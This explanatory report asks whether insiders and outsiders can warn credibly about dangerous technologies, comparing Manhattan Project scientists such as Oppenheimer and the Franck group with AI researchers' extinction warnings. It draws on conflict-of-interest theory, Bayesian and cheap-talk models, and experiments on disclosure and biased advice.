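# Can scientists who build a dangerous technology warn credibly about it, from inside or outside?

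## What makes a warning credible, and who counts as an insider

In November 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, called the bomb "an evil thing" in his *Address to the American Philosophical Society*. He said such weapons could be cheap and that if anyone used them again, it might be by the thousands. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years helping to train AI models, resigned from the company Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. The International Business Times quoted his posts in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

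Both men warned about something they had helped to build, and people disagree about whether that makes a warning more credible. Some think insiders' alarm should count for most, because insiders know what the technology does and have some say in what happens to it. NDTV made this case for Coxon in *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, writing that he "wasn't watching from the outside". Others think that insiders have salaries, shares, friends and reputations at stake, and that the people worth hearing are those without such ties, who have independence and, their admirers add, moral clarity. Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "credible", "insider", "conflict of interest" and "moral clarity", which are all used loosely.

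### The bomb project and the AI companies

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, traces it to a 1939 letter in which the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to get an atomic bomb before Germany did. The US Army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, and Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. They tested one on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and then Nagasaki. The project cost two billion dollars of public money, and its scientists worked for salaries under military secrecy.

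AI is mostly a private business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) are among the leaders, Meta and xAI compete with them, and many of their employees hold shares. On 30 May 2023 the chief executives of the first three, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They declared that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it does pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, but no leader of Meta.

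The sentence contains no probability, date or proposal, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Its sponsors themselves made the comparison with the atomic bomb. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes Oppenheimer, and in it the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, calls for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

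### Deserving belief, being believed, being heeded

In this report, a warning is credible if it gives a reasonable listener good reason to think the danger more likely than they did before. People may still disbelieve a credible warning, or believe it and not act.

A credible warning can turn out to be false. When Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom only the winter before, and it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. The letter deserved belief on the evidence available then, and the American government's response to it changed the world, even though Germany never built a bomb.

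Credibility depends largely on the speaker's competence, meaning the ability to know whether the danger is real, and sincerity, meaning that they say what they believe. Influence, the power to change what an institution or a government does, adds to neither. Posner makes this point about the Manhattan Project scientists, who knew the risks of their work better than anyone but felt powerless to limit it.

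A speaker can go beyond his competence in the middle of a speech. Oppenheimer told the Philosophical Society that anyone who estimated the price of a bomb from the wartime bill (two billion dollars, two bombs dropped) would guess too high by a factor of about a thousand. He had every reason to be right about this, and the arsenals of the Cold War showed that he was. In the same address he said that in a world of atomic weapons "wars will cease", but the Korean War began less than five years later. Two weeks before the address, he had told his old colleagues at Los Alamos that he did not know much about practical politics. A careful listener should have trusted him much more on the price of bombs than on the prospects for peace.

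The same gap exists in AI. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. After Coxon's resignation, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50%. The magazine Nautilus reported both figures. Yet in a 2023 article, summarised in Gardels's *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at the Quebec AI Institute called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". All of these people know the technology well, but they disagree widely about what future systems will do to the world, which knowing how a system behaves today does not settle.

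Sincere insiders can also be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself in a runaway loop, but no such AI appeared in that time.

An insincere speaker may understate a danger, although most people worry more about exaggeration. Oppenheimer described a colleague who understood as well as anyone "how much more terrible" atomic weapons could become, but who advised him not to dwell on their terrors in public for fear of turning people against science. Coxon made a similar claim about AI, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and voice fear in private. This is one man's report of private conversations, and outsiders cannot easily check it, but if it is right, the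 public statements of AI company leaders understate what they believe.

None of this guarantees an audience. In 1945 Szilard drafted a petition about the use of the bomb, and between 70 and 155 project scientists signed it, but according to Nautilus it never reached President Truman. A warning can also find an enormous audience for reasons unrelated to its merits. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon's announcement drew over 115 million views within about a day. But more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to reach and the political moment, and doubts that the argument had changed. Someone who began to fear AI that week because the post was everywhere may have formed a true belief,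 but a false rumour that spread as widely would have given them the same grounds for believing it.

A warning can also be widely believed and still not lead to action. When the Center for AI Safety released the 2023 statement, it cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future, but AI companies kept building more capable models.

### The positions a warner can hold

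An insider works for, leads or formally advises the institution that builds the technology, and has access to its private information. An outsider has no current post or advisory role there. A former insider is therefore an outsider, but one with inside knowledge that goes out of date. Both groups vary widely, as the examples below show.

| Position | Example | What the speaker can see | What ties the speaker |
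|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Nearly everything | Office, reputation, the company's fortunes |
| Ordinary employee | Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic | Own work and that of close colleagues | Salary, shares, colleagues |
| Official adviser | Oppenheimer in 1949, head of the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission | Secret briefings | Confidences, standing with officials |
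| Former employee | Jacob Coxon | What he saw before September 2026 | Shares in OpenAI |
| Founder of the field who has left industry | Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | Inside knowledge, now some years old | Reputation, a part in creating the methods |
| Academic who never joined | Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook | Published work and what companies choose to share | University post, scholarly reputation |
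| Independent publication | The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | What contributors and sources disclose | Readers' support, reputation |

People often belong in both halves of this table. On 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director, Oppenheimer spoke to the Los Alamos scientists as a "fellow worrier about the fix we are in", in a speech the laboratory later published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). But he was also a technical adviser to the secretary of war, and so still inside the government that owned the laboratory. He told the audience that he could not repeat what officials had said to him in confidence.

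Coxon is an outsider to Anthropic but, as Mills reported, still owns OpenAI equity, so his departure cut only some of his ties to the industry. David Krueger, who responded to Coxon's posts by apologizing to people just learning of the danger, is a professor in Montreal and used to work at Google DeepMind. Even the *Bulletin*, an independent publication founded by Manhattan Project scientists, is a mixed case. In July 1953 it published Oppenheimer's *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* while he was still a government consultant.

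So being an insider is better understood as a matter of degree, and its different aspects, such as access and money, can change separately. A duty of silence can outlast both. When judging a particular warning, it is more useful to know what the speaker could see, and how recently, than where he or she works now.

### Conflict of interest

The usual charge against insiders is that they have a conflict of interest. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, defined the term precisely for medicine in 1993 and restated his definition in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. Secondary interests are other things the professional may want, most obviously money, but also advancement, recognition and favours for friends or students. A conflict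 of interest exists when circumstances, on a reasonable view of past cases, create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one. For someone who warns of a dangerous technology, the primary interest is an accurate account of the danger.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not the person gives way to it, so attributing one to an AI executive or a Los Alamos physicist is not an accusation. In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee of the US National Academies, building on Thompson's work, described the finding of a conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the professional in it. The conflict need not involve money. Thompson explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than other interests, not because it corrupts more. The colleague who wanted Oppenheimer to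 play down the bomb was protecting the reputation of science, which was also a secondary interest but would not have appeared in any register of shareholdings.

Conflicts of interest also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely the undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the tie is longer and closer, and the person has more freedom to decide. Harm is greater when more is at stake, more people are affected, and no one can hold the person to account. A laboratory technician has a milder conflict than the principal investigator. By the same reasoning, a junior engineer with a few shares has a milder one than the chief executive who decides what to release. When the subject is human extinction, though, the possible harm from either one's distorted judgement is about as large as it can be.

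Thompson gives a reason to consider a speaker's interests as well as the warning itself. Most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge its content, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This applies to warnings about extinction, where a judgment after the damage would come too late. But he does not conclude that people with conflicts of interest should be silent. A scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent may have to help design its trial, because nobody else knows enough. Much the same is true of insiders who warn about a technology. Their conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent checks on what they say rather than dismiss it.

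People often confuse conflict of interest with bias, lying and hypocrisy. Suppose an engineer owns shares in the AI company that employs her. That alone is a conflict of interest. If the shares lead her, without her noticing, to read an ambiguous safety test as reassuring, she is biased. The Online Ethics Center, in *Conflicts of Interest*, considers unintentional bias potentially more serious than deliberate misconduct because the people who have it are unaware of it. If she thinks the model is dangerous but tells a regulator it is safe, she is lying. If she urges every company to stop training larger models while training one herself, she can be accused of hypocrisy, but her warning may still be sincere and correct.

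On the day of the extinction statement, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin* why companies keep releasing and improving a technology they fear so gravely. The question bears on their sincerity, since we might expect people who truly foresaw disaster to stop, but it isn't decisive. Coxon explains Anthropic's conduct by saying that its people believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must develop the technology first. That belief may be foolish, but people who hold it can still be sincerely afraid.

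### What "moral clarity" could mean

The claim that outsiders have moral clarity could mean that they see the moral question better. Distance may help people see it, but it cannot be necessary, because scientists on the same project disagreed about using the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told the Los Alamos scientists that they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and added, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." Someone who did not share the profession's creed might have asked why not. But in June 1945 Szilard, James Franck and Glenn Seaborg, all project scientists, urged military leaders to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, while Oppenheimer helped with the technical planning of its use.

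"Outsider" could also mean someone who does not share responsibility for the harm. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, could mock the 2023 signatories without having to explain why she was building what they feared. Oppenheimer had to say "we have made" the weapon. Coxon, who told an interviewer he had thought "I can't be part of this anymore", stopped adding to his responsibility when he left, but the models he had helped to train remained. People who do not share responsibility may be easier to listen to, but that is not evidence about the size of the danger, and they have usually seen less of it.

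For credibility, the most important difference between insiders and outsiders is how freely they can speak. Oppenheimer said he would have liked to address the Los Alamos scientists earlier, but "I couldn't talk to you as a director". Hinton, according to Nautilus, resigned from Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. When insiders have to hold back, listeners can learn almost nothing from their silence, and a former insider may be the first person able to report what many of them think. But how much they hold back depends on the institution. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

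## How much to believe a speaker who has something to gain or lose

Hubinger presumably risked annoying his employer by speaking so openly, and many people will have believed him more readily because of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when they are right to do so and roughly how much difference the risk should make.

To apply Bayes' rule to a warning, a listener needs three numbers: how likely the danger seemed before the warning (the prior), how likely the speaker would be to warn if the danger were real, and how likely he would be to warn if it were not. The warning should change the listener's belief only to the extent that the last two numbers differ.

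### One warning from three speakers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. Of 1,000 technologies like it, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. A speaker who neither gains nor loses by warning gives warnings for 80% of the dangerous ones (160) and, mistakenly, for 20% of the safe ones (also 160). Half of her warnings are true, so a listener who hears one should now think the chance of danger is 50%.

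A speaker who would lose his job or his savings by warning keeps quiet more often. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, 200 are dangerous, and he warns in 40% of the dangerous cases and 4% of the safe ones. He gives 80 true warnings and 32 false ones, so his warning should raise the listener's estimate of danger from 20% to about 71%. A speaker who gains by warning might do so in 90% of the dangerous cases and 60% of the safe ones. He gives the most true warnings, 180, but also 480 false ones, so his warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%.

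| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 4% | 71% | 14% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |

A speaker's silence is also evidence of whether a technology is dangerous. The disinterested speaker says nothing about 40 dangerous technologies and 640 safe ones, so her silence should lower the estimate from 20% to about 6%. The speaker with something to lose says nothing about 120 dangerous technologies and 768 safe ones, so his silence should lower it only to about 14%. His silence is the least reassuring of the three, even though his warnings are the most convincing. If fear for his job kept him quiet in every case, his silence would leave the estimate at 20%. The speaker who gains by warning is quiet about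 only 20 dangerous technologies and 320 safe ones, so his silence is as reassuring as the disinterested speaker's.

How much to believe AI company leaders who warn of danger depends mostly on how often they would warn if the danger were not real. People who think the companies gain from alarm put this false-alarm rate high, while people who think talk of extinction frightens customers and invites regulation put it low. Both sides could agree that the leaders would probably warn of a real danger, and the exact chance that they would matters less. If that chance is 90%, as in the example, a listener who hears a warning should put the probability of real danger at 27% when the false-alarm rate is 60%, at 53% when it is 20%, and at 85% when it is 4%. Raising the 90% to 100% while leaving the false-alarm rate at 60% only moves the answer from 27% to 29%.

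We can't measure this rate directly, because nobody can rerun the last ten years with harmless AI and count the warnings. A listener can look for indirect signs, such as what the speaker said before he had any stake in the industry, and can also ask exactly what he is warning about. A chief executive's warning that AI in general may one day be catastrophic belongs in a different row of the table from his warning that the product his company released last week is unsafe.

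### Advice from someone who leans the other way

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert used a model to show that a decision maker who cares only about choosing well, and who has to rely on imperfect advice, should sometimes consult advisers who already lean the way she does rather than neutral ones. The result does not depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and gave the reason for it. When an adviser recommends something against his known bias, the surprise alerts the leader to a problem in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

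Suppose a government will restrict the technology only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 60%. On the invented figures above, after consulting the disinterested speaker it would put the chance at 50% if he warned and 6% if he didn't, so it would do nothing in either case. After consulting the speaker who loses by warning, it would put the chance at 71% or 14%, so his warning would change what it does. On this reasoning, a politician who doubts that AI is dangerous should talk to engineers who love it and see whether any of them are worried.

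The argument holds only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans. If she mistakes someone who gains by warning for someone who loses by it, she will give the warning 71% credence when she should give it 27%. The adviser must also be willing to go against his leaning when the facts are strong enough, since an adviser who always says the same thing is useless whatever his reputation. And the advice must be too coarse to convey everything he knows. If he could give her all his evidence in a form she could assess, his leaning would matter much less.

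Which speaker is more useful also depends on how much persuading the listener needs. A government that would act on a 30% chance of danger does better with the disinterested speaker, provided that threshold reflects the relative harms of needless restrictions and unchecked danger. Her warning is enough to make it act, and she misses only 20% of the dangerous cases, while the speaker with something to lose misses 60%. So a warning against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence, but a government that relied only on such warnings would often get none when the danger was real.

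### When talk costs nothing

So far the speakers have only warned or kept quiet. Real speakers can also say how bad they think the danger is, and those who want a strong response have a reason to overstate it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such a speaker through what economists call "cheap talk", which takes no effort or sacrifice and which nobody can check.

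In the simplest version of the model, the danger is a number *m* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows *m* and sends a message. The listener then chooses a response *y*, such as how strictly to regulate. She wants the response to match the danger, so her loss is (*y* − *m*)². The speaker wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount *b*, so his loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)². Both know *b*. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call *b* the conflict of interest, and give the example of a manager who wants to invest more than shareholders would like because he enjoys running a larger firm.

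Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the listener takes every figure at face value. A speaker who sees a danger of 0.3 will then report 0.4, because that gets him the response he wants. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1, he will report 0.5, and so on until the figures mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker can still be believed if he only says which of several broad ranges the danger falls in. Each range has to be wide enough that he would not gain by naming the next higher one.

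At the border between two ranges, the speaker must be equally content with the response to either message, so each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. For *N* ranges, the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be below 1 because the ranges together fill an interval of length 1. The largest whole number *N* that meets this condition is the largest number of distinct messages that a listener can believe.

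With *b* = 0.05, three messages are possible, because the formula gives 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. They cover dangers from 0 to about 0.13, from 0.13 to about 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. With *b* = 0.1, only two messages are possible, with the border at 0.3. The listener responds to the low message with 0.15 and to the alarm with 0.65, the middle of each range. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between these two, so he has no preference between the messages. But he uses the same alarm for every danger above 0.3, so the listener cannot tell a danger of 0.35 from one of 0.95.

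With *b* = 0.25, the formula gives exactly 1, but it must be below 1 for two messages to work. The speaker can then convey nothing, and the listener should ignore him and respond with 0.5 whatever he says. He may know exactly how large the danger is and would benefit from being able to prove it, but she has no reason to believe anything he says.

The opposite happens when the speaker wants a weaker response than the listener does. If he wants it lower by 0.1, the border moves to 0.7. He sends his reassuring message for everything below that and sounds the alarm only above it, so the listener should respond to his alarm with 0.85 instead of 0.65. This supports the earlier point about warnings against interest.

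The formula gives only an upper limit on the number of messages. A speaker and listener may use fewer, or the listener may ignore the speaker altogether, which game theorists call babbling. Babbling is the only possible outcome when their interests are completely opposed, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. *Cheap Talk* traces the contrast between shared and opposed interests to Thomas Schelling in 1960 and says that the cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel's work. Their central theorem is still valid, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

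If this model applies to the 2023 statement on extinction, a listener who thought the signatories wanted a somewhat stronger response than she did could have learned from the statement that they put the danger above some level, but not how far above. The statement's vagueness does not show that the signatories were biased, though, because a sentence written for many people to sign would probably be vague anyway.

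### What makes talk easier to believe

Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out the sacrifices people can make to show that they mean what they say. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. It works if someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to make it. In the invented example, the prospect of losing his job cut the speaker's true warnings by half, from 80% to 40%, and his false ones by four-fifths, from 20% to 4%. His warning became more convincing because the risk deterred false warnings more than true ones. If it had halved both, to 40% and 10%, warnings would have become rarer but no more convincing, and hearing one would still have left the listener at 50%.

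Resigning from a well-paid job in order to warn is a costly signal, provided that fame or the next job does not make up for the loss. The strength of the signal depends on the net loss the speaker expected when he acted. The most extreme case is "burned money", where a speaker publicly destroys some of his own wealth to show that he is serious. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* notes that every outcome possible with free talk remains possible, without anyone burning any money, when speakers are able to burn it. A listener should therefore be careful about concluding that a researcher who stays in his job does not believe his own warning.

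The model also leaves out reputation, since the speaker talks once and never meets the listener again. People who want to be heard again have a reason to be accurate, but concern for reputation can also distort advice. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) studied experts who want to look well informed to an audience that later compares their advice with what happened. Such experts can credibly convey the direction of what they know but not its strength, and the audience can distinguish at most two messages. To the extent that Hubinger or Irving cares about seeming well informed, this is some reason not to read too much into the gap between their estimates of the chance of extinction.

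Evidence that others can check would change the situation much more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under the older approach, a company with an excellent safety result would publish it, so a listener who hears nothing should suspect that the result was poor. A company with the second-best result then has a reason to publish too, so that nobody mistakes its result for something worse, and the same reasoning applies to each lower result in turn. This depends on outsiders knowing that the company ran the test.

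Listeners can also consult several speakers whose interests differ. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a question has several dimensions, a listener who hears more than one biased speaker may be able to learn everything they know. Roughly, she relies on each speaker for the part of the question on which his interests do not conflict with hers. The debate over AI has several dimensions, including how dangerous the systems are, which companies are careless and what the law should require. A company leader may be a poor guide to what the law should require, but a good guide to which companies are careless when he says his own is.

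Even a single speaker with a strong bias can sometimes be useful. Chakraborty and Harbaugh accept that cheap talk about one issue works only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large, but they show that strongly biased experts can still make believable comparisons between issues. For example, someone who wants the public to be as frightened as possible about everything may still be worth hearing on whether AI-designed viruses are a bigger worry than AI-run cyberattacks.

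A listener often has to choose between a speaker who knows more and one who shares her goals, and the choice between insiders and outsiders is similar. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with two possible advisers, one politically aligned with her but less informed, the other better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader who began by consulting both may have to drop the aligned one, because only then will the informed one keep telling her the truth. If his bias grows further, she should replace him with the aligned one. Even in this simple model, neither kind of adviser is always the better choice, because it depends on how biased the informed one is.

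### How listeners treat interested speakers

Experiments suggest that real listeners adjust in the right direction, even though they don't do these calculations. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented arguments for stronger or weaker law enforcement, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. Rozenberg Quarterly's social psychology textbook *Being Human* recounts that the criminal had little success when he argued for leniency, which would have suited him, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement. Readers had no reason to think well of his character, but they seem to have reasoned that a criminal would hardly say such a thing unless he meant it.

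Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined this reasoning more closely in 1978. Their participants learned about a speaker's background and audience, then read his speech favouring environmental protection over business interests. A speaker with a pro-environment background may have come to hold a one-sided view, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. A speaker facing a pro-environment audience may be telling listeners what they want to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. When the speech contradicted what participants expected from the speaker's background or audience, they thought him less biased and moved further towards his view. The distinction is useful for AI because a researcher who has spent ten years among people who fear superintelligence may have a knowledge bias towards alarm even if he has no reason to misreport what he thinks.

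In both experiments the participants knew which position served the speaker's interests. People in the AI dispute disagree about this, so one listener can take a chief executive's warning as a confession while another takes it as an advertisement. Listeners' scepticism may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles from sources they trusted or distrusted. For a piece on atomic submarines, the trusted source was Oppenheimer and the distrusted one was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students discounted material from distrusted sources when they read it. Over time they tended to separate the content from the source, and accepted more of what they had initially rejected.

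A common remedy is to make speakers disclose their interests so that listeners can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make matters worse. They asked students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of coins in six jars, worth $18.16 on average. The 147 students were divided into estimators, who saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, and advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and the researchers told the estimators this in only one. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages.

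| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

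Advisers with a conflict of interest gave figures about $3 above their private estimates, and disclosing the conflict raised that gap to about $7. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate, or may have felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice somewhat more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration.

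The evidence that disclosure harmed the estimators is less clear than the evidence that it made the advice worse. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes made estimates more accurate. Without disclosure, estimators with conflicted advisers were about as accurate as those with unbiased ones. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off. Estimators also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers tried to correct for the underestimation by comparing estimates with what unbiased advisers privately thought the jars were worth. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 with unbiased advisers, $4.52 with undisclosed conflicts and $6.20 with disclosed ones.

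A second experiment in the dissertation dealt with some of these weaknesses. The 261 participants estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, about which they had much better information, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. On average, unbiased advisers suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,394. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, and Cain reports that its effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

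People find it hard to ignore a number even when they have good reason to. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some of the students that the figure came from someone trying to mislead them, and told them in which direction. The students' answers followed the suggested figures anyway, and the warnings made no significant difference. This may matter for the probabilities of extinction reported in the press, since a reader who distrusts the person who said 50% may still start from 50% when forming her own opinion.

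Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online. He measured participants' errors against what unbiased advisers thought the jars were worth. Errors were 36% larger with undisclosed biased advice than with unbiased advice, and disclosure increased them by a further 34%. These results closely match the original ones, but Robertson generated the advice from the averages of the 2005 experiment, so he confirmed how listeners respond to worse advice without testing again whether disclosure makes advisers give it. Disclosure helped when an unbiased adviser was also available, presumably because participants could rely on that adviser instead. Having an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else he tested, though participants were poor judges of when they needed one.

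*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other researchers' experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers could build reputations, listeners could punish bad advice, or professional norms required putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Advisers often knew the range containing the true value and gave figures outside it, so listeners could later see that they had lied. In medicine, Cain and Banker argue, the right answer is usually uncertain and the bias is usually unintentional. The objection is good, though Cain was defending his own earlier result. The article declares no conflict of interest, but by Thompson's definition a researcher's stake in his own findings is also a secondary interest.

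Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tried to combine reputation with real uncertainty in an experiment with 72 participants over many rounds. "Investors" chose an expert, heard the expert's estimates for two jars of coins, picked a jar and then gave the expert a rating of one to five stars, which other investors could see. An expert earned 75 cents each time an investor chose him and another 50 cents if the investor then picked a particular jar. Investors never learned exactly what the other jar was worth, so they could not be sure whether they had received bad advice. Without disclosure, the experts showed little sign of bias, which suggests that concern for their ratings kept them honest. With disclosure, they began to favour the jar that paid them, in a way that investors found hard to detect. The study is small and the stakes were modest, but of these experiments it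 is the closest to the position of a public figure who has a reputation to keep and makes claims that few people can check.

None of these experiments involved public warnings about a technology, and the sums were a few dollars. They still give reason for caution about a common defence of AI company leaders, that everyone knows they own shares and can allow for it. People do allow for it, but perhaps not enough, and a speaker who has openly declared an interest may feel less need to restrain himself. The findings apply equally to leaders who gain by playing the danger down.

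### Sincere speakers who are wrong

These methods can help a listener judge whether a speaker is sincere and how far his interests may have biased him, but not whether he is right. In the invented example, the speaker could instead be an engineer who gains nothing by warning and always says what she believes, but is a poor judge of danger. If she comes to believe there is danger in 90% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones, her warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 27%. That is no more than a warning from the speaker who profits by it would, because a false alarm misleads the listener just as much when it is honest.

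Someone who gives up a fortune to warn of a danger shows how strongly he believes in it, but this doesn't show that he is right, because people have given up fortunes for false beliefs. The former OpenAI engineer whom Newport recalls might well have been willing to bet his savings on his forecast, but it was wrong.

More sincere speakers do not necessarily make a warning stronger evidence. If two disinterested speakers reach their conclusions independently, their warnings together should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 80%, but if the second is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 50%, where the first warning left it. Many who signed the 2023 statement worked in the same few companies and read the same papers, so their signatures were much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would have been.

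## Atomic scientists who warned from inside the government

People who fear what their institution is building often stay because they think they can do more good inside than out. In the summer of 1945, some American atomic scientists working for the government opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan. In October 1949, the government's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, an adviser on both occasions, had to defend his advice in 1954 at a hearing on his security clearance.

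### The Franck Report

Until August 1945 only an insider could warn about the atomic bomb, because hardly anyone else knew of it. The government hid the project from most of the cabinet and nearly all of Congress, the historian Barton Bernstein wrote in *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (1995). Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, who had built the first nuclear reactor and worked out how to extract plutonium, were the first to raise organised doubts. By 1945 the main effort had moved elsewhere, which, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), gave them more time and distance to reconsider.

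By then military preparations were well advanced. In September 1944 Groves had the air force create a group of 1,750 men to practise dropping atomic bombs. The Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* records that planners had a list of possible targets in Japan by the end of that year. The Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, met on 31 May and 1 June 1945. It recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff on the committee's work. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the flurry of activity that followed.

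Seven of the Chicago scientists wrote a report in about a week. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Nazi Germany, chaired the group, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. The other members were Szilard, Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson and J. C. Stearns. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, first argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, a claim the scientists were well placed to make. The basic physics was common knowledge, and Russian scientists had understood its implications by 1940. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, so it would very probably have uranium. American industry would produce more and better bombs, but this would not make the country safe, because being outnumbered might tempt an enemy to strike first. The scientists thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome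 the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

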